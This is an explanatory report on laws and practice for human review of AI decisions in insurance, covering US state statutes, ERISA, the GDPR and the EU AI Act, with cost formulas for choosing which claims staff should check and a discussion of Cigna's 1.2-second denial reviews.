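KFF counted nine states with laws on AI in health insurance in April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). The number has since grown to at least 14. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed laws in 2026 (Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington) and six that had earlier ones (Arizona, California, Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas). Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) adds Minnesota, whose law took effect on 25 August.

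The total depends on what counts as such a law. A strict count of AI laws would leave out Arizona, whose statute doesn't mention AI. Illinois is on the list for a 2026 law about payment codes, but KFF reports that the state also has a law under which only a clinical peer may deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer that operates nationally should therefore check the wording of each state's law rather than rely on a published total.

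The number has probably not risen much since the summer, because only seven legislatures were still in session, according to Manatt Health. Bills in New Hampshire and Louisiana had died by July, and Pennsylvania's had stalled.

### Why most employer plans fall outside state law

Many large US employers pay their staff's medical bills from their own funds instead of buying health insurance, and hire an insurer to process the claims. This is called a self-insured or self-funded plan. Most workers with health cover from an employer are in such a plan, according to KFF.

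These plans come under a federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA). ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans but makes an exception for state insurance law, so states can still regulate a policy that an employer buys from an insurer. ERISA also forbids states from treating a self-funded plan as an insurer, so the exception doesn't apply to self-funded plans and ERISA overrides state law.

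Two people in California may therefore carry insurance cards from the same insurer and have different rights. SB 1120 requires a licensed professional to decide any denial for someone whose employer is a small firm that bought a policy. It probably doesn't apply to someone whose employer funds its own plan, even though the same insurer processes the claims.

ERISA, a federal law, gives members of employer health plans some protection. It requires a "full and fair" review of claims and obliges those who run a plan to act in its members' interest, and members can appeal to an independent reviewer. However, the Department of Labor has not explained what a full and fair review means when an AI system is involved. KFF describes a case in which the department accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without assessing medical necessity for each one. The administrator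 settled, and a fund will compensate patients. Many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials of prior authorization, but the pledge is voluntary.

States have more freedom to regulate their own employees' health plans, because ERISA does not cover government plans. Washington's law includes health plans for public employees, and Connecticut announced AI rules for its state employee plans in September 2026 (Golvala, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*, 2026).

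### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

President Donald Trump's administration wants to replace many state AI laws with a national standard. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Department of Justice to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones by 11 March 2026. By about July the Commerce Department had not published its list, according to Manatt Health, and the Department of Justice had acted only against Colorado.

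The Colorado case concerned a broad 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, not denials of care. The company xAI challenged the law on 9 April 2026 with the department's support. A federal court suspended enforcement on 27 April, and in May the state replaced the law with a much narrower one. Colorado's separate law on AI in health insurance decisions is still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

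An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a general override would need an act of Congress. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The administration has since recommended that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws but preserve general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. KFF considers it an open question whether rules on insurance claims would be overridden or preserved. A June 2026 draft bill would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models, which is different from an insurer's use of them.

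None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, so insurers still have to comply with existing state laws. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that states were regulating AI more despite the president's warning. A company that delays hiring reviewers in the hope of a federal override would be in breach if none arrives.

### Home, motor and flood claims

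Outside health insurance, the main proposal is New Jersey's bill A5494. It would prohibit insurers from using AI to make the final decision to deny a home, car or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*, 2026).

On 16 November 2026 the Assembly's science and technology committee advanced a bill on AI in insurance claims, very probably A5494 (Brodner, 2026, *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*). To become law, it still needs the approval of the full Assembly and the Senate, and the governor's signature.

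No state appears to have enacted a comparable law for home or motor claims in 2026. Florida came closest with a House bill that would have covered insurers generally, including those that cover workplace injuries, but it died in a Senate committee on 13 March (Florida Legislature, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, 2026). Hawaii Legislature's *S.B. No. 2953* (2026), which would have regulated AI in home underwriting as well as in health insurance, also failed.

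The Florida bill applied to reduced payments as well as denials. A rule that covers only denials might leave underpayments, such as those from the hire-car fault, entirely to the system.

Two health insurance laws enacted in 2026 require human involvement in downcoding, in which an insurer replaces the billing code on a claim with one that pays less. Indiana has required a licensed physician to oversee AI downcoding since 1 July. From 2028, Illinois will allow automated tools to flag a claim but require a person to make or review every downcoding decision, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

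### The right to a person under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers every line of insurance. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so customers don't have to object for it to apply.

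Three exceptions allow a company to automate the decision: if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must provide human intervention on request and let the person state their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorizes automation must include its own suitable safeguards.

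For the fictional motor insurer, an automatic refusal of a €2,000 claim almost certainly falls under Article 22, because it determines what the customer can collect under the policy. The insurer might invoke the contract exception by arguing that automation is necessary to perform 100,000 contracts a year promptly, but the necessity test is demanding, and its staff already settle 40,000 claims themselves. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use this exception even where a person could have made the decision. The insurer could instead ask customers to consent to automated decisions, but they must be free to refuse, so it would still need staff to decide some claims.

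National law can make this simpler. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers automate a decision under an insurance contract if the decision grants the customer's request. A German insurer can therefore pay claims automatically, but it needs another legal basis to refuse them automatically.

The contract exception alone does not permit an automated decision based on health data, such as a medical report in a life insurance application or an injury claim. The insurer also needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

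The Court of Justice widened the meaning of "decision" in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a debt. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but not the weight of each factor. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

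The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the agency that knew how the score was calculated could claim that it had decided nothing, and the lender that made the decision did not know.

The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that an insurer buys from a vendor. Suppose claims handlers refuse 980 of every 1,000 claims that score above 90. Even if the handlers sign every refusal, a court might well find that the score determines the outcome and that Article 22 applies to the vendor. The Court set no percentage, so the insurer should record what evidence beyond the score the handlers used and how often they decided against it. European data protection authorities also expect a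 reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result.

### Oversight of the whole system under the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which in insurance are those that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health cover. Motor and home insurance are not included, and the wording does not mention claims handling or fraud detection. The exact boundary is still disputed. Actuaries, for example, have campaigned to exclude generalised linear models (GLMs).

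The EU and US rules focus on different decisions. An AI system that sets a health insurance premium is high-risk under the AI Act, but one that refuses to pay for an operation under the same policy falls outside that category. The US state laws regulate the refusal but not the premium. In Europe, a customer refused payment by such a system would have to rely on the GDPR.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,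 training, authority and support. An insurer that builds its own pricing model has both sets of duties.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of a pricing model, but a person doesn't have to approve each premium. Suppose a life insurer's model prices 200,000 applications a year and starts charging 40% more to applicants who take a common blood pressure drug. The overseer doesn't need to see every application, but must have figures that reveal the pattern and must be able to suspend the model. If the model also refuses applicants automatically, Article 22 of the GDPR applies as well, and those applicants can ask for a person to review the refusal.

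These duties apply from 2 December 2027. Guides that give the original date, 2 August 2026, are outdated. The GDPR duties are already in force.

### For and against a duty of human decision

The main argument for reserving a decision for a person is that a model may miss what is unusual about a case. Supporters of SB 1120, quoted by the California Senate, said that an algorithm lacks full information about a patient's history and needs. The patient's doctor can also try to persuade a named professional, who can lose their licence over bad decisions.

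There is some evidence of harm, but much of it is disputed. A class action filed in 2023 accuses UnitedHealthcare of using a model with a 90% error rate to deny care to elderly patients. A federal court let parts of the case proceed in February 2025, but that does not establish that the figure is right. The Kansas researchers also cite a 2024 survey in which 61% of physicians were concerned that insurers' use of AI was increasing denials, though the survey did not measure the number of denials. The federal case about bulk denials is more useful for choosing a remedy. It may not have involved AI, which is a good reason to prefer Arizona's approach of regulating the review, whatever software the insurer uses.

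Delay is a serious objection to having people decide refusals. Suppose the motor insurer's handlers can decide 15 refusals a day and normally receive 12. A hailstorm brings 60 a day for ten days, leaving 450 undecided. Once the daily number returned to 12, the handlers could work through the backlog at only three cases a day, which would take 150 working days. Customers whose claims the system had wrongly marked for refusal would wait for their money, and the others would wait to learn that they need to appeal.

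The insurer can limit the delay by letting the system keep paying valid claims and training other staff to help after a storm. In health care, the law can set a deadline. California gives insurers five business days for most decisions made before or during treatment and 72 hours for urgent ones. The duty to use a licensed professional doesn't extend either limit.

The cost of the duty depends on how thorough the review is. If a handler costs €45 an hour, deciding 3,000 refusals a year at 20 minutes each would cost €45,000. A full independent assessment of 45 minutes each would cost about €101,000, and clicking "agree" after one minute would cost €2,250. All three could leave the same signature in the file, so an insurer under pressure to save money has a strong incentive to choose the last.

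The best argument against the laws as most states have written them is that human review may exist in name only. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a person to sign off on AI decisions without specifying what that means. A nominal review could even leave customers worse off than an openly automated decision, because they may believe someone has considered their case and not appeal. Reviewers also tend to accept the machine's output, even when they aren't rushed.

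Florida's failed bill, *CS/CS/HB 527* (Florida Legislature, 2026), offered a partial remedy. It would have required a qualified person to analyse the facts and the policy terms independently of the AI system and to check the accuracy of the system's output. The business lobby Associated Industries of Florida opposed the bill, according to AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026). The requirements would have made reviews slower and more expensive, but an examiner could have asked to see the independent analysis, which is harder to fake than a signature.

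Requiring a person to make the decision is easier to justify for denials of care than for prices. A health insurer denies a limited number of requests, each denial can do serious harm, and a physician can judge the case from the medical record. A motor insurer may use one formula to quote a million premiums a year, and underwriters can rarely judge a single quote. Overseeing the whole pricing system is more likely to find errors than reviewing quotes one by one.

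### The duties by type of decision

The table includes New Jersey's bill for comparison. "Human decision" covers laws that require a person to make the decision and laws that require a person to review it before it takes effect.

| Decision | Place | Duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of care as medically unnecessary | California | Human decision by a licensed professional; AI may not deny, delay or modify care | 1 January 2025 |
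| Same | Texas | Human decision; AI may not make any part of the denial | Law passed in 2025 |
| Same | Arizona | Human decision: the medical director reviews each denial | After 30 June 2026 |
| Same, for prior authorization | Washington | Human decision by a licensed professional | 11 June 2026 |
| Same, for prior authorization | Iowa | Human decision by a qualified reviewer or clinical peer | 1 July 2026 |
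| Denial of care or cover for it | Minnesota; Alabama | Human decision; AI alone may not deny | 25 August 2026; 1 October 2026 |
| Same | Colorado, Georgia, Utah | Human decision; insurer may not rely on AI alone | 1 January 2027 |
| Denial of care under Medicare Advantage | United States | Human decision: a suitable professional reviews the denial | January 2024 |
| Denial of care under a private employer's self-funded plan | United States | "Full and fair" review; no specific rule on AI | In force |
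| Payment under a lower billing code | Indiana; Illinois | Human decision: physician oversight in Indiana; a person makes or reviews each change in Illinois | 1 July 2026; 1 January 2028 |
| Denial of a home, car or flood claim | New Jersey | Human decision, if bill A5494 passes | Not law |
| Solely automated decision with a significant effect, any line | European Union | Prohibited unless an exception applies; person on request under the contract and consent exceptions | May 2018 |
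| Risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance | European Union | Human oversight of the system | 2 December 2027 |

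## Choosing which other decisions need human review

Where the law does not require human review, the insurer must choose which decisions its staff review. If the fictional motor insurer had its staff examine all 60,000 claims that its AI system settles each year, it would lose most of what it gained from automation. It can choose in three steps. It first lists the decisions that a system should not make alone because the possible harm is too severe or too hard to undo. For the others, it compares the cost of errors with the cost of review. It then picks a form of review for each type of decision.

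### Harms to exclude before counting costs

The exclusions come first because a rare disaster can add little to the average harm per decision. Suppose a system that cancels policies makes a ruinous mistake once in 10,000 cases, and each mistake costs the customer €100,000. The average harm is €10 per cancellation, which may be less than it costs to have a person check it.

The insurer would also struggle to prove that the mistake is that rare. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) calculates that if testers find no errors in n independent cases, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Getting that limit down to 0.1% takes about 2,995 cases without an error. Getting it down to 0.01% takes almost 30,000, or about 100 years of cancellations for an insurer that cancels 300 policies a year.

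Lonkar's paper is theoretical and concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, but its order of steps suits insurance. A system must meet a fixed limit on each critical type of error before the company compares costs. The company sets these limits in advance, as it does for other tests before release.

Two of the IAIS risk criteria help identify the exclusions: how easily the insurer could reverse the outcome and compensate the customer, and whether the decision affects vulnerable people. The motor insurer might exclude cancellations of compulsory cover, because a customer could be driving illegally before anyone corrects a mistake. It might also exclude fraud accusations and final settlements of serious injury claims. AI can still collect the documents for these decisions and advise the person who makes them.

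An insurer may want to ban some uses of AI even if a person would review the decisions. The German insurer Allianz says in *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, a company page last updated in March 2026, that it rules out social scoring, emotion recognition to assess employees, and AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities.

The list of exclusions should be short. Handlers who must personally decide a third of all claims will have little time for each, and people also make irreversible mistakes.

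### Five forms of review

The forms of review differ in how many cases a person sees and in whether the person acts before or after the customer receives the decision. The table compares them on the same 60,000 claims, using invented costs.

| Form | Cases a person sees per year | Cost per case | Yearly cost | Person acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides with AI advice | 60,000 | €15 | €900,000 | Before |
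| Person approves each output | 60,000 | €3 | €180,000 | Before |
| Person handles referred cases | 6,000 | €25 | €150,000 | Before |
| Person checks a sample | 6,000 | €20 | €120,000 | After |
| Person reviews only on appeal | 600 | €45 | €27,000 | After |

A handler who decides with AI advice starts from the file and treats the advice as one source among several, whereas one who approves AI outputs starts from a finished answer. At €45 an hour, €3 pays for four minutes of a handler's time. That is enough to check that a payment matches a windscreen invoice but not to reconsider who caused a collision, so an approval that quick is not full human review.

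The insurer can refer claims to a person when they exceed a certain amount, lack documents, or differ from those it tested the system on. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tried this last kind of referral on software that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. Their rule assumed at least a 50% chance of error for unfamiliar data. When they moved the software to ten other river stations, the rule referred every case to a person. This policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. An insurer that takes a system into a new country should expect its staff to do most of the work at first.

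Checking a sample of decisions after they have gone out is too late to protect those customers, but it can reveal a fault that affects many. The sample has to be random and include claims on which the system was confident. Review on appeal costs the insurer the least because most people never appeal, but it misses customers who do not realize that they were underpaid. An insurer can combine these forms, for example by paying most claims automatically, referring some to a reviewer, sampling the rest and hearing appeals from anyone.

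Reviewers work faster when they can see where an answer came from. Lonkar would show them the extracted figure, the exact text and its place in the document, any rule the system applied, and the results of automatic consistency checks. A handler could then see, for example, that the system had misread €1,250.00 as €12,500.

The time staff need to check AI flags can make a large difference to the relative costs of review methods. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-benefit payments. If staff needed 2.5 minutes to check each error flagged by AI, selecting cases by risk alone cost a median of 8.0 times as much as a method that also used the flags. If they needed ten minutes, it cost 4.2 times as much.

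### What Allianz reports

Allianz has described three of these forms in its own operations, and this account relies entirely on the company's claims. Its Insurance Copilot provides AI advice. Allianz says the claims handler verifies the information and makes the final decision. The tool is also meant to prevent "unnecessary payouts" by flagging factors that adjusters might miss. Advice that mainly gives reasons to pay less can bias a decision even when a person makes it.

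The second example is Project Nemo, which started in Australia in July 2025 and handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, from November 2025, describes seven AI agents that check the cover, the weather and signs of fraud, calculate the payment and write a summary. A person then makes the payment decision, and an Allianz executive said of the project that "payout decisions are never automated". Allianz says the project cut processing time by 80%.

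The page from March 2026 describes the Australian system differently. It says that possible rejections go to experienced handlers but does not mention a person approving each payment. Allianz may have begun to pay some of these claims automatically, or the later description may be less detailed.

The third example is German pet insurance, where Allianz reports that it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025 and that cases go to staff when the system is uncertain. Yet in the November article, the same executive called a "human in the loop" a core principle of all the company's AI applications. The phrase evidently covers both a person who approves every payment and one who sees only the cases the system is uncertain about, so anyone assessing an insurer's claim to have a human in the loop should ask which form of review it uses.

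Allianz gives no error rates with these figures. The 49.7% shows how much work the system does, but a system could reach that percentage while paying many customers the wrong amount.

For the industry as a whole, EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) says only that insurers most often use AI with human oversight and that some systems are highly automated.

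### Letting AI approve but not deny

Sending possible rejections to a handler follows a common rule that AI may approve but not deny. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI's New Role in Prior Authorizations* says that many US health insurers now promote this split, in which AI quickly approves requests that meet the guidelines and a clinician "owns every denial". PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* notes that nearly all state laws on AI in health insurance follow the same pattern.

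The rule protects the customers who have the most to lose. Suppose the motor insurer's system marks 3,000 claims a year for refusal and is wrong about 5% of them. Without review, 150 customers would each lose €2,000, or €300,000 in total. If handlers review all 3,000 claims at €25 each and correct 60% of the errors, the reviews cost €75,000 and save 90 customers a total of €180,000.

However, the rule can let fraud through. IAIS warns that generative AI can produce a picture of a car with false damage. Fraudsters who learn that the system pays claims of up to €3,000 without review can submit fake ones for €2,900, and handlers will never see them because they review only possible refusals. The insurer can reduce this risk by having the system also refer suspicious claims to staff. Staff can also check a random 2% of approvals before payment, so that fraudsters can't be sure of avoiding human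 review. This would mean checking 1,200 claims a year, at a cost of €30,000.

The rule can also miss underpayments, because they count as approvals. A handler sees a €2,000 claim if the system refuses it, but not if the system pays €1,100, although the customer has lost €900.

Language models get the amount wrong more often than the decision on whether to pay. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on 3,780 motor, property and health claims. They correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. Kimi-K2.6, the best model at deciding whether to pay, got both right in 64%. Four claims experts who judged about a tenth of the case families were right about 97% of the time on the decision and 96% on the amount. The comparison favours the experts, because they could see the individual rules and the models could not when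 making these final decisions.

The claim files were synthetic, and the published scores do not separate underpayments from overpayments. The scores still show that an insurer cannot judge a system by how often its yes-or-no decisions are correct. In 48% to 67% of cases, the models also reached the right decision despite getting at least one underlying rule wrong. Staff who review a sample should therefore check the reasons as well as the result, because the same wrong reason may produce a wrong payment on a later claim.

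Underpayment also carries a legal risk. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers advise US policyholders in coverage disputes to seek information about the insurer's AI. They argue that software designed to optimize payouts may support a claim that the insurer acted in bad faith.

To close the gap, the insurer can treat a payment as an adverse decision if it is less than the amount claimed minus the agreed deductible. It should also count claims that customers abandon after repeated requests for documents or photographs, since these requests can end a claim without a denial. Neither measure would catch the hire-car fault if the customer never named an amount, so the insurer still needs to check a sample of claims approved in full.

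### When a review is worth its cost

For decisions that are not excluded, let p be the chance that the system's output is wrong, H the harm of an error, r the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and c the cost of one review. Without review, the expected harm is p × H. With review, a share 1 − r of the errors remains and the insurer also pays c. Review therefore costs less overall when

c + p × (1 − r) × H < p × H

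which simplifies to

p × r × H > c

The threshold for p is c ÷ (r × H). With c = €25, it looks like this for a wrong denial and a wrong payment:

| Output | H | Threshold if r = 0.6 | Threshold if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | €2,000 | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Payment | €300 | 13.9% | 27.8% |

If the system is wrong on 5% of both denials and payments, and reviewers catch 60% of errors, staff should review the denials but not the payments. This matches the approve-but-not-deny rule, but the result depends on the amounts. At the same catch rate, review is worth its cost above an error rate of 4.6% for an approval that underpays a claim by €900, and above 42% for the refusal of a €100 claim. With a 5% error rate, the insurer should, on cost alone, review the approval and automate the refusal.

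Halving r doubles both thresholds. With r = 0.3, reviewing denials that are wrong 3% of the time would no longer be worthwhile. The insurer should therefore measure r in its own claims department before relying on either column.

The formula undervalues sampling because it treats each claim separately. If a payment system has a 1% error rate, far below the 13.9% threshold, then under the formula nobody would check its payments. But if a reviewer finds the hire-car fault in one claim, the insurer can correct all the other claims with the same fault. Most of the benefit of sampling comes from finding such faults sooner, and the insurer has to estimate that benefit separately, using the detection time and the number of claims affected.

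### When reviewers reverse correct decisions

Reviewers also change outputs that were right. Let w be the chance that a reviewer wrongly reverses a correct output, and G the harm when that happens. Review then pays only when

p × r × H > c + (1 − p) × w × G

If a handler wrongly reverses a denial, the insurer pays €2,000 that it did not owe. With r = 0.6, the denial threshold rises from 2.1% to 3.7% if handlers wrongly reverse 1% of correct denials (w = 1%), and to 9.6% if they wrongly reverse 5%. At the 5% rate, handlers reviewing 3,000 denials, of which 5% are wrong, would correct 90 errors and make about 143 new ones.

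According to Yu and colleagues, when reviewers judge each case afresh, review raises accuracy only if the reviewers are more accurate than the system *on the cases they review*. For one set of river predictions, they calculated that reviewers would break even at 93.05% accuracy, and their simulations gave a similar figure. A claims handler who is right 90% of the time would therefore add errors to easy claims that the system gets 98% right, but would reduce errors in hard claims that it gets 70% right.

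Lonkar recommends recording four outcomes of review: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else. An insurer that records only how often reviewers overrule the system cannot tell whether they corrected errors or changed correct outputs.

### When there are too many cases to review

The cost of a review also depends on how busy the reviewers are. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the cost of delaying other work while someone checks an AI draft. If a hailstorm doubled c to €50, the denial threshold would rise from 2.1% to 4.2%. The insurer would then review fewer denials just when unusual claims were arriving. It could instead drop some checks on small payments, where an error does less harm.

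When staff cannot review every case above the threshold, they should consider how much a review is likely to achieve, as well as how likely the case is to be wrong. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) multiply the chance of error by how easily someone can correct it and by its impact, then divide by the cost of review. They tested this ranking on 720 constructed answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review a fifth. Ranking by risk alone left 88% of the wrong answers uncorrected, while their ranking left 72%. Both methods selected almost the same number of wrong answers, but theirs selected more that had a clear correction.

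The experiment had no human reviewers and used fixed rules to decide which answers were correctable. The better ranking left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because they tended to be harder to fix. In one run it skipped every answer that exaggerated the scope of a finding. An insurer that ranked all its decisions this way could leave its most serious cases unreviewed, so it should still set these aside for human review in the first step.

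### Stated confidence and measured error rates

The easiest source for p is the confidence that the system reports with each answer, but that figure can be badly wrong. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models' reported confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions. Their reported confidence in predicting a person's age at death to within a year was 34%, although the true chance of being right was about 10%. On some easier tests they were underconfident.

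Higher confidence was associated with higher accuracy in that study, so the scores could still help to rank cases. Newer results are less encouraging. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a narrow task, identifying a writer's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

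Suppose the claims system refuses a claim with 99% confidence. If the insurer takes that score literally, p is 1%, which is below the 2.1% threshold, so nobody reviews the refusal. But if refusals with that score are actually wrong 10% of the time, p is 10%, and the insurer should review every one of them.

It is safer to estimate p from claims that staff have checked, separately for each type of claim and range of confidence scores. By Lonkar's formula, an insurer needs about 143 independently checked denials with no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate for denials is below 2.1%. If any of those denials is wrong, it needs to check more. The insurer should keep reviewing denials until it has that evidence.

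A more elaborate error detector may not be worth buying. Yu and colleagues built one that combined six signals. It ranked errors slightly better than the prediction software's own probabilities did but led to higher costs, equivalent to 0.57 reviews a day compared with 0.42. Those probabilities came from a statistical model and already predicted its errors fairly well, so the result supports using simple scores like these only where the insurer has tested them.

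### Whose losses count

An insurer that counts only its own losses will get the wrong answer from the formula. It saves €2,000 when it wrongly denies a claim, unless the customer successfully contests the decision. If one customer in ten does, the insurer's expected loss is €200, and the threshold for reviewing a denial rises from 2.1% to 20.8%. The insurer bears the full loss from an overpayment, so the threshold for reviewing a payment stays at 13.9%. It would then review payments more readily than denials, the reverse of the approve-but-not-deny rule.

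This is a realistic danger. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) calls for stronger governance so that AI tools do not entrench "incentives to deny or delay treatment". H should therefore count harm no matter who suffers it. Compliance staff are better placed to set H than a claims department with a savings target.

Even then, a calculation in euros favours customers with expensive claims. With r = 0.6, the threshold is 2.1% for a wrongly denied €2,000 claim but 10.4% for a €400 claim. Owners of old cars would get less protection than owners of new ones, although €400 may matter more to them.

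A right to be heard is even harder to price. If the system were never wrong, the formula would give review a value of zero, yet a customer might still want to explain their case to someone. The insurer could add an amount for this, but any amount above €25 would by itself justify human review of every denial, and a few euros would change almost nothing. Since the result depends on the amount chosen, the insurer may as well decide directly whether customers should have a hearing.

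The argument for pricing such things anyway is that reviewers' time is limited. Time spent hearing objections to €40 refusals can't be spent on a €4,000 one, so the insurer is making a trade-off even if it sets no prices. A workable compromise is to set minimum standards first, for example that every refused customer can reach a person with the power to change the outcome, and that the rate of wrong denials stays below a set limit in every customer group. The insurer can then use the formula to allocate the remaining time.

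### Four decisions worked through

The table applies the procedure to four decisions, with r = 0.6 and invented amounts and error rates. The life insurance case belongs to a different insurer.

| Decision | H | c | Threshold | Assumed error rate | Form of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen payment | €300 | €25 | 13.9% | 2% | Automatic payment, with a sample |
| Injury settlement | €15,000 | €180 | 2.0% | 10% | Person decides with AI advice |
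| Life insurance refusal | €8,000 | €90 | 1.9% | 5% | Person decides with AI advice |
| Fraud accusation | €10,000 | €225 | 3.8% | 40% | Investigator decides after hearing the customer |

**Windscreen claim.** The insurer pays automatically and checks a sample, because it can correct a wrong payment later and the error rate is well below the threshold. For a €400 refusal, the threshold would be 10.4%, so cost alone would not justify using a handler for refusals either. The insurer still has a handler review them because its minimum standard requires it and EU data protection law restricts fully automated refusals. Reviewing 500 such refusals a year would cost €12,500.

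**Injury claim.** A final settlement usually prevents the customer from claiming more if the injury gets worse, so the insurer excludes the settlement from automation in the first step. The most disputed question is often whether the accident caused the injury. *InsClaimBench* tested six models on three parts of claim assessment, and all six were least accurate at working out what happened and what caused it, with 70% to 76% accuracy. The AI system can summarize medical reports and find similar cases, but a handler decides on the cause and the amount. Once the handler has accepted the injury, the system could still pay parts of the claim automatically, such as an €80 physiotherapy bill.

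An underwriter should make every decision to refuse life insurance, because a wrongful refusal cannot be corrected once the applicant has died without cover. The underwriter should also decide any offer at a higher price or with reduced cover, because a system that is only allowed to approve applications could still turn someone away by quoting three times the standard premium.

Some approvals also need human review. An insurer that accepts a seriously ill applicant at the standard price may be bound by the policy for 20 years. If a wrong acceptance costs the insurer €5,000 on average, review is worthwhile when the error rate is above 3.0%. Automatic acceptance is then sensible for applicants with simple medical histories, but not for everyone the system would approve.

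**Fraud accusation.** At the assumed error rate, 800 of the 2,000 customers the system refers each year are honest. The investigator should treat the score as a reason to look for evidence and should hear the customer's explanation before the insurer refuses the claim or reports the person. The exclusion would still apply even if the error rate fell to 1%, because a false accusation is hard to undo. To limit the wait for honest customers, the insurer could require a first decision within five working days on whether to continue the investigation.

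Investigators who see only flagged claims cannot learn which frauds the system misses. The insurer can add a few hundred randomly chosen, unflagged claims to their caseload each year without telling them which ones these are. If investigators find these claims suspicious almost as often as the flagged ones, either the system is missing a lot of fraud or the investigators are too quick to suspect people.

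## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

The rule for when a review is worth its cost depends on the share of errors reviewers correct. The examples so far have assumed 60%, but the true figure could be close to zero if reviewers approve whatever the system produces. The main question in two disputes over US health insurers is whether reviewers did this.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is software that Cigna uses after a patient has had a test or treatment. It compares the procedure on the doctor's bill with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure necessary. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signs the denial.

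In March 2023, ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records of this process. Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At eight minutes a claim, Cigna would have needed about 150 full-time reviewers. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. Former employees said the medical directors did not see patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

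Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". On an undated page, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna says that PxDx only matches codes, without algorithms or AI, and covers about 50 low-cost procedures. It says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and medical directors review the rest. According to Cigna, patients have already been treated, so a denial affects only the payment, and their doctors can resubmit the claim with a corrected code.

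The 94% figure covers approvals, but the dispute is about how carefully doctors reviewed the denials. Cigna may well be right that PxDx is too simple to count as AI, but a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds provides no more protection against errors from a simple program than from a complex one.

The patients who sued Cigna had plans that required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that the plan's plain wording does not let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also let a claim proceed under the California law that reserves denials based on medical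 necessity for licensed professionals.

This was a ruling on whether the case could continue, so the judge assumed that most of the allegations were true. But Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the patients. They had no evidence to the contrary, so they lost the parts of the case that depended on PxDx having been used. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, according to Courthouse News.

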